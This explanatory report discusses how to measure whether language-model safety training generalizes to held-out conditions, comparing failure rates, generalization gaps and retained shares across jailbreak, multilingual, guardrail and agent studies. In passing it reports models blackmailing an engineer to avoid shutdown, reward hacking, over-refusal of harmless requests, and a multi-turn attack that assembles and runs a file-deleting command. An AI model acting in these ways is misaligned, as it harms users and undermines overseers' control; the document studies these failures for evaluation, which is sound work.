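# Metrics for reporting how well safety training generalizes to held-out conditions

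## What does a held-out safety test measure?

A held-out safety test measures how often a language model behaves unsafely under conditions that its developers deliberately kept out of its safety training. Safety training is any training meant to reduce a model's harmful or misaligned behavior. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then train the model on much smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions and declines dangerous ones. They can't write an example for every language, topic, software tool or trick that users will bring, so they rely on good behavior spreading to cases they left out. A held-out test checks whether it does.

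The most common kind of safety training is refusal training. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 5,000 illegal requests paired with refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Afterwards, the model gave unsafe answers to 3.5% of plain illegal requests. The researchers then tried jailbreaks, which are rewordings or disguises that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The model gave unsafe answers to 50% of requests rephrased in the past tense and 92% of requests presented with persuasive arguments.

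Some safety training targets harmful actions that no user asked for, rather than failures to refuse a request. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes training against blackmail. In fictional scenarios, earlier Anthropic models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

### How a test becomes a number

The basic score is the failure rate, the share of test cases in which the model behaves unsafely. When the test cases are harmful requests or jailbreaks, researchers usually call it the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the fraction of attacks judged to have elicited undesirable behavior. The judge may be a person, a simple search for certain phrases, or another language model.

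The judge's mistakes go straight into the rate. Let α be the true failure rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The rate one should expect to measure is then

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two models each have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. By the formula, this happens if the judge catches 90% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe answers, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. Two tests of a single model could differ for the same reason. A judge that is much less accurate in Zulu than in English could produce different results in the two languages even if the model behaved identically in both.

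The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the number of attempts. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that allowed one method 392 tries per request and its rival only one. They also found harmless test prompts labeled as harmful, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering such a prompt raises a model's measured failure rate.

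A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't record how bad a failure was. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) objected to the practice of counting every non-refusal as a successful attack, because a model can agree to help and then write something useless. It found that this scoring made jailbreaks look significantly more effective than human judgments did. It proposed a graded score instead, with a prompt (reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026) that has the judge record whether the model refused and then rate the response from 1 to 5 for how convincing it was and again for how specific. Cai and colleagues, as summarized in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), go further and propose separate scores for whether the model broke a safeguard, whether the response had enough substance to be useful, and whether the harmful content was accurate.

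Graded scores are also common in tests that involve no attack. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses realistic conversations to test traits such as honesty and caution, each with its own grading criteria. Training on this data raised the average score on new conversations of the same kind from 0.406 to 0.607. An average like this doesn't show how many conversations went well, because a score of 0.6 could come from a model that scores 1 in 60% of conversations and 0 in the rest, or from one that scores about 0.6 in all of them.

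### In distribution and held out

An in-distribution test uses new prompts in the same languages and styles as the safety training data. A held-out shift is a test condition that the developers deliberately kept out of that data. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, for example, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built safety training data in 44 languages and tested the resulting models in 60, including 16 that were not in the training data.

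For a language model, "held out" can only mean held out of the safety training, because pretraining may already have covered the condition. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly out-of-distribution data is hard to define for models with such broad pretraining. To get a clean case, it uses a small model trained from scratch on machine-written stories without spelling mistakes, and then adds typos. According to *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), public safety datasets may also have been in the pretraining text, so transfer from one to another only partly tests generalization. The paper adds a new pool of hand-written examples, checked to ensure that no prompt matches its earlier data.

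Dividing tests into trained and held-out conditions is a simplification, because held-out conditions differ in how far they are from the training data. In the study by Neuwinger and colleagues, the 16 held-out languages include Bosnian, Galician, Hausa and Zulu. After training, the 8-billion-parameter version of the open Swiss model Apertus had an attack success rate of 0.9% in Bosnian and 0.8% in Galician, but 6.9% in Hausa and 9.7% in Zulu. The training data included Croatian and Serbian, which are very close to Bosnian, and Portuguese, which is very close to Galician. Results also varied among the trained languages. In Amharic, which was one of them, the attack success rate of another model, Olmo, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%.

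Developers describe being out of distribution as a matter of degree. OpenAI calls its evaluations "progressively more out-of-distribution" from the training data, and Anthropic calls one training set "more" and another "extremely" out of distribution. Anthropic's experiments also show that whether a test is held out depends on the training set. Training on scenarios very similar to the blackmail test could cut the blackmail rate, but it did not improve results on a separate, broader assessment. Anthropic then trained a model on conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The blackmail test is held out for that model, which did as well on it as a model trained on a much larger set of near-copies of the test's scenarios.

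Test conditions can also differ from training in several ways at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that for language models the task rule, prompt style, tools or safety policy can change as well as the inputs, and it counts the scoring rule as part of the test distribution. By that definition, many tests labelled "in-distribution" include some shift. Wang and colleagues took their training requests from one public dataset and their in-distribution test from two others. Neuwinger and colleagues trained on prompts derived from one collection and tested on prompts derived from another, so their test in the trained languages contains a mild shift, and their test in other languages adds a change of language. The grader can also change. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used two language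 models to supply training scores, then evaluated each trained model with the grader it had not been trained on, which guards against rewarding a model that has merely learned one grader's quirks.

### The four failure rates

With one in-distribution test and one held-out test, and with a model before and after safety training, there are four numbers to measure.

| | In-distribution test | Held-out shift |
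|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | b_in | b_out |
| Trained model | t_in | t_out |

The untrained baseline is the same model without the safety training under study, though it may have had plenty of other training, including earlier safety training. Every cell in a column should use the same prompts, and the whole table should use the same judge and number of attempts. Otherwise a difference between two cells may have nothing to do with the model.

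The summaries a reader can compute from a study depend on which cells of the table it reports. From t_out alone, a reader learns how often the trained model fails under the shift, but not what effect the training had. The raw generalization gap, which is the trained model's extra failures under the shift, requires t_in and t_out. The held-out safety gain, which is the improvement over the baseline, requires b_out and t_out, whether it is expressed in percentage points, as a proportion or in odds. The retained share, which compares the held-out gain with the in-distribution gain, requires all four rates. Effective robustness, which is held-out performance beyond what in-distribution performance predicts, requires t_in and t_out for both the model being evaluated and a set of other models.

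Many studies do not report all four numbers. *SG-Bench*, a benchmark for how well safety generalizes across tasks and prompt types, assessed 13 finished models, so it has only trained-model results. The figures from Wang and colleagues quoted above are t_in (3.5%) and t_out (50% and 92%). Without a baseline, they do not show whether refusal training helped against persuasive arguments, did nothing, or made matters worse. A second comparison in the same paper includes a baseline, the ready-made Llama 3 8B Instruct. The paper's own method, which trains the model to reason about safety before it answers, reduced failures from 1% to 0% on plain requests, from 21% to 6% on past-tense ones, and from 32% to 26% on persuasive ones.

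The missing baseline matters because b_out can be well above or well below b_in, and it is hard to guess which. In the Neuwinger study, Olmo's attack success rate before training averaged 24.3% in the languages that training would later cover and 15.1% in the held-out ones. After training, the rates were 2.8% and 3.3%. The held-out languages therefore started out safer, perhaps because a model that writes poor Welsh or Georgian also writes poor instructions for a crime in them, though the study did not test this. *ACTR* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a held-out language started out much less safe. Its method trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in six languages, including Chinese but not Swahili. The attack success rate fell from 9.2% to 1.0% in Chinese and from 62.9% to 1.3% in Swahili.

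This report uses an invented example from here on to keep the arithmetic simple. Two teams start from the same baseline model, apply different safety training, and run the same two tests.

| Failure rate | In-distribution test | Held-out shift |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 40% | 20% |
| Method A | 4% | 8% |
| Method B | 16% | 10% |

As with Olmo, the baseline fails less often on the held-out test. Method A fails less often than method B on both tests, at 4% against 16% on one and 8% against 10% on the other. A summary that ranks B above A therefore doesn't measure which model fails less often.

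### Score direction and blanket refusal

A lower failure rate is better, but on many other safety scores, higher is better. Someone who subtracts one score from another without checking the direction can mistake an improvement for a deterioration. For example, one test used by Jagadeesh and colleagues measures reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The model trained for beneficial behavior scored 0.400 and the comparison model 0.136. The paper reports every score so that higher is better, so the trained model cheated less. A reader who took the scores for failure rates would conclude that the training had nearly tripled the cheating.

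A high refusal rate is good on harmful requests and bad on harmless ones, and papers often print the two side by side. Expressing every score so that lower is better, before computing anything, avoids confusion. If a score is the share of cases that went well, subtracting it from 100% gives a failure rate. For example, a model that refuses 77% of harmful requests has a failure rate of 23%, provided that every non-refusal counts as a failure.

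A more serious problem is that a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. A program that replies "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to every message has a failure rate of zero on any set of harmful prompts, in every language and against every jailbreak, so its safety appears to generalize perfectly. Real models drift toward this behavior when safety training teaches them to react to alarming words. They may then refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question that an overcautious model may refuse.

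An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that scores on harmful prompts can hide a large increase in refusals of harmless requests. Their method updates only a small, carefully chosen set of a model's internal units, and as a control they ran the same training on randomly chosen units. On one multilingual set of harmful prompts, training the chosen units lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 15.5% to 1.6%, and training the random units lowered it to 1.9%. But the refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 4.4% to 6.4% with the chosen units and to 52% with the random ones.

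How often a model refuses harmless requests can't be inferred from how often it complies with harmful ones, or the reverse. Across 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found practically no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). One of the models, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Some researchers combine the two rates into one number. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses the F1 score, which rises when a model refuses more harmful requests and falls when it refuses more harmless ones. The score is useful for ranking methods, but reporting both rates is safer because the score depends on how many harmful and harmless prompts the test contains and doesn't show which rate changed.

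The harmless requests also need to come from both conditions, since over-refusal can spread to held-out cases just as safety can. Neuwinger and colleagues paired their harmful prompts with harmless twins, which kept the wording but had a harmless subject. With training, Olmo's average refusal rate on these twins rose from 2.7% to 19.8% across the non-English languages. In Bosnian, a held-out language, it rose from 0.8% to 28.3%. The rate hardly changed in English, so a check in English alone would have missed the problem. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable, but imperfect labels can hardly explain a rise of this size on the same prompts.

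The figures for methods A and B cover only harmful prompts. Few developers would choose A if it had reached its 4% and 8% by refusing half of all harmless requests. The comparisons below therefore assume that A and B refuse harmless requests equally often.

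## How much less safe is the trained model on held-out tests?

The quickest way to summarize a held-out result is to subtract the trained model's in-distribution failure rate from its held-out failure rate. The difference is the raw generalization gap:

raw generalization gap = t_out − t_in.

A positive gap means the model fails more often under the shift. Method A's gap is 8% − 4% = +4 percentage points, and method B's is 10% − 16% = −6 points. If a lower gap is better, B ranks higher, although A fails less often on both tests.

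A can't overtake B by improving on the held-out test, because even with no held-out failures its gap would be −4 points, which is worse than B's. The untrained baseline has a better gap than either, at −20 points, so a developer who chose by this gap would skip the safety training.

The gap is still useful for other purposes. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists this gap, the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance, among the usual robustness metrics. Researchers often compute it from accuracy by subtracting the held-out score from the familiar one, which gives the same number.

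Outsiders can compute the gap without a baseline, which helps because companies often release a model without the version that preceded its safety training. A large gap is also a sign that familiar tests may overstate safety. For example, the refusal-trained Llama model in the study by Wang and colleagues had a gap of 88.5 points between plain requests and those that came with persuasive arguments, so its score on plain requests greatly overstated its safety against persuasion.

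### What the gap mixes together

The model may fail more often on the held-out test because its safety training transferred poorly, because the held-out prompts are harder for any model, or because the two tests contain different proportions of harmful and harmless requests. A positive gap alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for dividing such a drop by cause. In one example, a model trained on data from West Virginia uses demographic data to predict whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% of the time in Maryland. Accuracy might have dropped because Maryland has more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict in West Virginia, because people of the same kind have different chances of employment in the two states, or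 because Maryland has kinds of people who hardly appear in the West Virginia data.

To separate these, the method compares the two tests on the kinds of cases that are common in both. Let S be a mixture of those shared kinds. Let F_in(S) be the model's failure rate on that mixture according to its in-distribution results, and F_out(S) its failure rate on the same mixture according to its held-out results. Then

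t_out − t_in = [F_in(S) − t_in] + [F_out(S) − F_in(S)] + [t_out − F_out(S)].

The first bracket is large if the shared cases are harder than the in-distribution test as a whole. The second is large if the model does worse on the same kinds of cases in the held-out test than in the in-distribution test. The third is large if the model does badly on kinds of cases that are rare or absent in the in-distribution test. To find the shared cases, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which test a case came from, and give the most weight to cases whose source it can't predict.

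Method A's whole gap could come from a change in the mixture of requests. Suppose it fails on 2% of easy requests and 22% of hard ones on both tests. If the in-distribution test has 90% easy requests and 10% hard ones, the failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 22% = 4%. If the held-out test has 70% easy and 30% hard, the rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 22% = 8%. The gap is 4 points, though the second bracket is zero because the failure rate for each kind of request is unchanged.

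In safety tests, the method can fail to find shared cases to compare. If every in-distribution prompt is in English and every held-out prompt is in Swahili, a classifier that reads the text can tell which set each prompt came from, so no cases are shared. Evaluators would have to group the prompts by some other feature, such as topic, which the method allows. It also allows grouping by the correct answer, which for a refusal test means separating the requests a model should refuse from those it should answer. Grouping by correct answer matters a great deal in the guardrail study below.

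### Which reference to subtract

Another way to deal with a harder test is to choose a different in-distribution reference. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, argues that the usual comparison changes both the test and the model's familiarity with it. In one of the datasets, models have to find the heads of wheat plants in photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to pick out. If the test regions are the denser ones, a model would score lower there even if it had trained only on images from those regions. To isolate the effect of the shift, one should keep the test fixed and vary the training data.

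| Reference | Training data | Test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | Familiar condition | Familiar condition | The two tests may differ in difficulty |
| Test-to-test | Held-out condition | Held-out condition | Needs a full training set from the held-out condition |
| Mixed-to-test | Both conditions | Held-out condition | Needs a second model and some held-out data for training |

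The raw gap uses the train-to-train reference. The test-to-test reference controls for difficulty most directly, but none of the datasets in *WILDS* had enough held-out data for it, so the benchmark uses the mixed-to-test reference where it can. In mixed-to-test, held-out examples replace some of the familiar ones in the training set, which stays about the same size.

The choice can make the measured gap much larger or smaller. For the wheat images, the train-to-train gap is about 26 points and the mixed-to-test gap is 13.7, so about half of the apparent drop in performance from the shift came from a harder test. In another dataset, the model has to recognize from microscope images which gene-silencing treatment a sample of cells received. There the train-to-train gap is 6.0 points and the mixed-to-test gap is 9.9. The familiar test happened to contain slightly more of the rarest cell type,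 on which the model does worst, and this hid part of the drop.

*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a similar benchmark for data that unfold over time, includes an artificial example in which every number can be worked out. A model has to sort signals into two classes. The high-frequency part of each signal indicates the right class 75% of the time in every condition. The low-frequency part indicates it 80% of the time in one training condition and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test condition. A model trained on the two training conditions learns to use the low-frequency part because it is more accurate there. The model gets 85% right on familiar data and 10% on the test, a gap of 75 points.

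No single rule that holds in every condition could close that gap, because the best such rule uses the high frequency and is right 75% of the time. When the test condition is added to the training data, the low frequency is right only 60% of the time on average, so the model learns the high frequency and scores 75% on the test. Measured against this reference, the gap is 65 points, which is the improvement available. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues found almost the same gap in real training runs, with test accuracies of 74.5% when the test condition was included in training and 9.8% when it wasn't. They also reject the test-to-test reference here, because a model trained only on the test condition could reach 90% by predicting the opposite of what the low frequency indicates, but would then fail on the other conditions.

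For safety training, the mixed-to-test reference means training a second copy of the model with the held-out condition included, then running both copies on the held-out test. Method B's original model fails on 10% of held-out cases. If a copy trained this way failed on 5%, leaving the condition out of training would have raised the failure rate by 5 percentage points, although B's raw gap is −6. This comparison requires another training run, and it can't be done for a jailbreak that nobody has thought of yet, which is often the case developers worry about most.

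### Ten guardrails on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports the raw gap as its headline result. The study tested ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen requests before they reach the main language model. It used 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the published prompts have an obvious purpose, such as a request for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. The new ones tend to be set in a respectable context, such as a supposed vendor's employee asking how to get into a database. The score is accuracy, the share of prompts on which the guardrail correctly blocks a harmful request or allows a harmless one.

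All ten guardrails were less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the best on the public prompts, dropped from 91.0% to 33.8%, a gap of 57.2 points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped only 6.5 points. Young concluded that guardrails should be judged mainly on generalization rather than overall accuracy. The table ranks the guardrails by gap and by accuracy on the new prompts.

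| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap (points) | Rank by gap | Rank on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 1 | 2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 2 | 1 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 3 | 8 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 4 | 6 |
| LlamaGuard-7B (estimate) | 41% | 10% | 31 | 5 | 10 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 6 | 3 |
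| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 7 | 7 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 8 | 9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 9 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 10 | 5 |

The paper's table of gaps omits LlamaGuard-7B, so the estimate here uses the model's overall accuracy of 38.0% and a 31-point drop shown in a chart. The drop is assumed to be LlamaGuard-7B's because it matches none of the other nine models. The chart also gives the smallest gap as 6.3 points, but the text gives 6.5, which matches the difference between the two accuracies.

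The rankings by gap and by accuracy on new prompts agree only loosely, with a rank correlation of about 0.30. The same two guardrails rank highest on both, so Young's suggestion that they may suit deployments facing new attacks doesn't depend on the gap. For the other guardrails, the gap is a poor guide to accuracy on new prompts. WildGuard-7B has the second-largest gap but the fourth-best accuracy on new prompts, while LlamaGuard-3-8B has the third-smallest gap but gets three-quarters of the new prompts wrong. Qwen3Guard-8B has the largest gap mainly because it did so well on the public prompts.

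The leaders' results also deserve some caution. Their scores on the new prompts are two prompts apart, and the sampling margin for that set is about 8 points either way, so the 6.5-point gap could be chance. In 11.1% of its responses, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B answered the request like a chatbot instead of classifying it. Young found that some of these answers contained the material that the guardrail should have blocked.

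A bigger problem is that the two sets contain different proportions of harmful prompts. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 (93%) are harmful. In the public set, 800 prompts are harmful and 500 are harmless, so 62% are harmful, if the paper's total of 510 harmless prompts across both sets is correct. The paper's list of sources contains 610 harmless prompts, which makes the list add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445. However, the total beneath the list is 510, and the paper's error counts also use 510.

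The difference in the share of harmless prompts can by itself produce a large accuracy gap. A guardrail that allowed everything would be right on 38.5% of the public prompts and 6.9% of the new ones, a gap of 31.6 points with no change in its behavior. LlamaGuard-7B is close to that, catching 4.5% of harmful prompts overall, and its estimated gap is 31 points. A guardrail that blocked everything would go from 61.5% to 93.1% and beat all ten guardrails on the new prompts. The new set has only ten harmless prompts, so accuracy on it is a poor measure of over-refusal.

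One can estimate how much of each gap comes from the mix by assuming that a guardrail's accuracy on harmful prompts, and its accuracy on harmless ones, are the same in both sets. The expected gap is then

0.316 × (accuracy on harmless prompts − accuracy on harmful prompts),

where 0.316 is the difference between the two sets in the share of harmful prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B gets 97.3% of harmless prompts right and 21.8% of harmful ones, so the mix would account for about 24 of its 26 points. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B it would account for 5 of the 6.5 points. For Qwen3Guard-8B, which is good at both, it would account for only 3 of the 57.

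Qwen3Guard-8B's drop reflects a much lower detection rate on the new harmful prompts. It classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, so it blocked at most 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 36%, compared with about 90% of those in the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B blocked between 19% and 27% of the new harmful prompts and about 22% of the public ones, so its detection rate may not have fallen.

It is less clear why Qwen3Guard-8B misses so many. Young suggests that it may have overfitted to public benchmarks, perhaps because their prompts were in its training data, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The new prompts may instead be harder. Some are also questionable tests of safety, such as a question about which processes a company uses to detect subtle wear in its machinery, and a request for a late refund because the customer's grandmother has died. The labelers agreed closely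 with one another, but a guardrail that lets such requests through hasn't obviously failed. A mixed-to-test comparison would help separate difficulty from poor transfer, but it would require retraining the guardrails on prompts like these.

A simpler fix for the class mix is to use the same requests in both tests. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) compares guardrails' verdicts on the same queries with and without the kind of text a system adds when it looks up documents before answering, so the proportion of harmful queries can't change. The added text flipped between 3% and 24% of the verdicts on user queries, depending on the guardrail, and on average 72% of the flips were for the worse. Pairing also reveals changes that a raw gap would hide, because a flip from wrong to right cancels one from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed 24% of its verdicts, and about 90% of those changes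 were for the worse, so its accuracy would have fallen by about 19 points.

### Small gaps in unsafe models

A model can have a small gap because it is unsafe in both tests, even when they use the same requests. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, measured the attack success rates of five fine-tuned models on 100 harmful prompts, in their original form and under a shift. Attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded 80.3% of the time on the original prompts and 78.0% under the shift, a gap of −2.3 points. Attacks on Llama3-8B succeeded 3.7% of the time on the original prompts and 67.7% under the shift, a gap of +64.0 points.

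Mistral-7B has by far the smallest gap of the five models (the next smallest is 51.0 points), but it also has the highest failure rate under the shift. Li and colleagues attribute the small gap to its high starting failure rate. That rate could have risen by at most 19.7 points, so the gap could not have been as large as Llama3-8B's. The rate fell slightly under the shift, but this isn't evidence of improvement, because the shifted rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. A model that complied with every harmful request on both tests would have a gap of zero, the same as a model that refused them all.

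## How much of the safety gain survives the shift?

Unlike the raw gap, the retained share takes the untrained baseline into account. It divides the safety gain on the held-out test by the safety gain on the in-distribution test:

retained share = (b_out − t_out) / (b_in − t_in).

A share of 100% means training removed as many percentage points of failure under the shift as on familiar prompts. A share of 0% means training made no difference under the shift, and a negative share usually means it made the model fail more often there.

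Method A's share is 12/36 = 33% and method B's is 10/24 = 42%. B ranks higher, as it did by raw gap, although A reduced held-out failures more (12 points versus 10). A's larger in-distribution gain lowers its share because that gain is the denominator.

The two metrics are linked by an identity:

t_out − t_in = (b_out − b_in) + (1 − retained share) × (b_in − t_in).

The first term is the untrained model's gap between the tests. The second is the part of the in-distribution gain that didn't carry over. For method A they are −20 and +24 points, which add up to its raw gap of +4. A gap near zero can therefore hide a large loss if the held-out test is easier by about the same amount.

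### Two older ratios

The retained share resembles a measure from research on domain adaptation, the problem of using a model on a different kind of data from the kind it learned from. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification* (2011), worked on programs that judge whether a product review is positive or negative. A developer might have labeled reviews of books but none of kitchen appliances. Let e(S, T) be the error rate of a method that trains on domain S and faces a test in domain T, and let e_b(T, T) be the error rate of a simple baseline classifier that both trains and takes its test in T. The transfer ratio is

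Q = the average of e(S, T) / e_b(T, T) over all pairs of different domains.

A lower ratio is better. At a ratio of 1, the method does as well without labels from the new domain as the simple classifier does with them.

This is a ratio of error rates, not of gains, and it doesn't involve an untrained model. The denominator is the same for every method, so a method can't improve its ratio by doing badly on familiar data. Suppose a simple reference model, trained on the held-out condition, failed on 5% of held-out cases. Method A's ratio would be 8/5 = 1.6 and method B's would be 10/5 = 2.0, so A would rank first.

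A closer relative is the performance gap recovered, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for weak-to-strong generalization. They wanted to know how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, describe the three models involved. The weak supervisor is a small model fine-tuned on correct labels. The student is a large model fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's labels, mistakes included. The ceiling is the same large model fine-tuned on correct labels. With accuracy as the score,

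performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. All three are scored on the same test, so differences in test difficulty can't distort the result. But the ratio is unreliable if the ceiling is barely above the weak supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it alongside the outperforming ratio, which compares the student with a strong model fine-tuned on the small labeled set that the weak supervisor learned from.

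A safety version could use the mixed-to-test reference described earlier, a copy of the model whose training included the held-out condition. If c_out is that copy's held-out failure rate, the ratio is (b_out − t_out) / (b_out − c_out). With c_out at 5%, method B recovers 10 of the 15 available percentage points, or 67%, and method A recovers 12, or 80%.

### Retained gains and retained scores

Papers also use "retention" for a different quantity, the held-out score divided by the in-distribution score. Method A responds safely in 96% of in-distribution cases and 92% of held-out ones, so it retains 96% of its score. Method B retains 107%. The baseline scores 60% in-distribution and 80% held-out, so it retains 133% even though it had no safety training.

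A ratio of scores tends to be close to 100% even when the baseline isn't so odd, because most of the score was there before training. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Teaching one of them to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe prompts, from 78.7% to 82.7%. When they repeated the training with mismatched reasons, each written for a different prompt with the same label, the classifier scored 81.1%. They report that it kept 60% of the gain, or 2.4 of 4.0 points. As a ratio of scores, the result would be 98%, but a classifier trained without reasons, and so with none of the gain, would get 95%.

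That comparison varies the training data and keeps the test fixed, but the same arithmetic applies when the test shifts. A retention figure above 90% means little without knowing which ratio was calculated.

### ReDiR on unseen tools

AI agents can run commands and change files, so one that follows a harmful request can do damage directly. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested defenses against attacks that spread a harmful goal over several messages. In one attack, the user asks for a function that returns half of a file-deleting command, then for a function that returns the other half, and finally tells the agent to combine the halves and run the command.

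Their own defense, ReDiR, processes the whole conversation before each action and adds a compact risk signal to the model's input. They trained the component that produces this signal on the same model's safe responses to single requests in which the harmful goal was plain. They compared ReDiR with MAGE, which uses a second model to keep notes on possible risks and check each action, and ToolShield, which tries out the tools in advance and gives the agent written lessons. ToolShield involves no training, but the retained share works for any before-and-after comparison of failure rates.

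All three defenses drew on the same 55 file-system tasks. Dai and colleagues then tested them on 295 tasks in eight other domains, including databases, a code-hosting site and online shops. The table gives the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded, without and with each defense. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Agent and defense | File system | Unseen domains | Retained share | Raw gap (points) |
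|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, ReDiR | 75.7% → 2.9% | 59.0% → 6.1% | 73% | +3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MAGE | 75.7% → 46.4% | 59.0% → 25.4% | 115% | −21.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ToolShield | 75.7% → 66.7% | 59.0% → 51.9% | 79% | −14.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B, ReDiR | 78.6% → 0.0% | 41.0% → 0.0% | 52% | 0.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MAGE | 78.6% → 38.6% | 41.0% → 15.9% | 63% | −22.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, ToolShield | 78.6% → 54.3% | 41.0% → 26.1% | 61% | −28.2 |
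| Gemma-4-E4B, ReDiR | 75.7% → 12.9% | 63.4% → 6.8% | 90% | −6.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, MAGE | 75.7% → 37.1% | 63.4% → 33.6% | 77% | −3.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, ToolShield | 75.7% → 57.1% | 63.4% → 49.2% | 76% | −7.9 |

A small difference between a defense's failure rates on the file-system domain and the unseen domains isn't good evidence of transfer, because even undefended agents failed 12 to 38 points less often on the unseen domains. Dai and colleagues conclude that ReDiR transfers consistently because its two rates never differ by more than 6.1 points. That largest difference is on Gemma, where ReDiR failed less often on the unseen domains. MAGE's rates on Gemma differ by only 3.5 points, yet a third of the attacks on unseen domains still succeeded against it.

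ReDiR on Ministral has the lowest retained share of the nine, 52%, even though it stopped every attack in both sets of tasks. The undefended agent failed on 78.6% of the seen tasks but only 41.0% of the unseen ones, so the largest gain available on the unseen tasks was 41.0 points, and 41.0/78.6 is 52%. By the identity above, the raw gap is zero because the held-out test was 37.6 points easier and the gain was 37.6 points smaller.

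The plain failure rates are more informative here than either summary. With ReDiR, between 0% and 6.8% of attacks on unseen domains succeeded, compared with 15.9% to 33.6% for MAGE and 26.1% to 51.9% for ToolShield. So the conclusion that ReDiR carries over to new tools looks right, although the 6.1-point figure is weak evidence for it.

The file-system column's 70 tasks include the 55 used to build the defenses, so the column could overstate the in-distribution gain and understate the retained share. With ReDiR, Qwen failed on 2 of the 70. If both failures were among the other 15 tasks, the failure rate on those tasks would be 13%, and with the same baseline the retained share would rise from 73% to 85%.

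ReDiR's share also depends on what counts as a failure. On the unseen domains, the undefended Ministral agent carried out 41.0% of the attacks and deliberately stopped 38.3%. The remaining fifth ended some other way, and the researchers mention timeouts and invalid actions as possibilities. If every task without a deliberate stop counts as a failure, ReDiR's share on Ministral rises from 52% to 71%.

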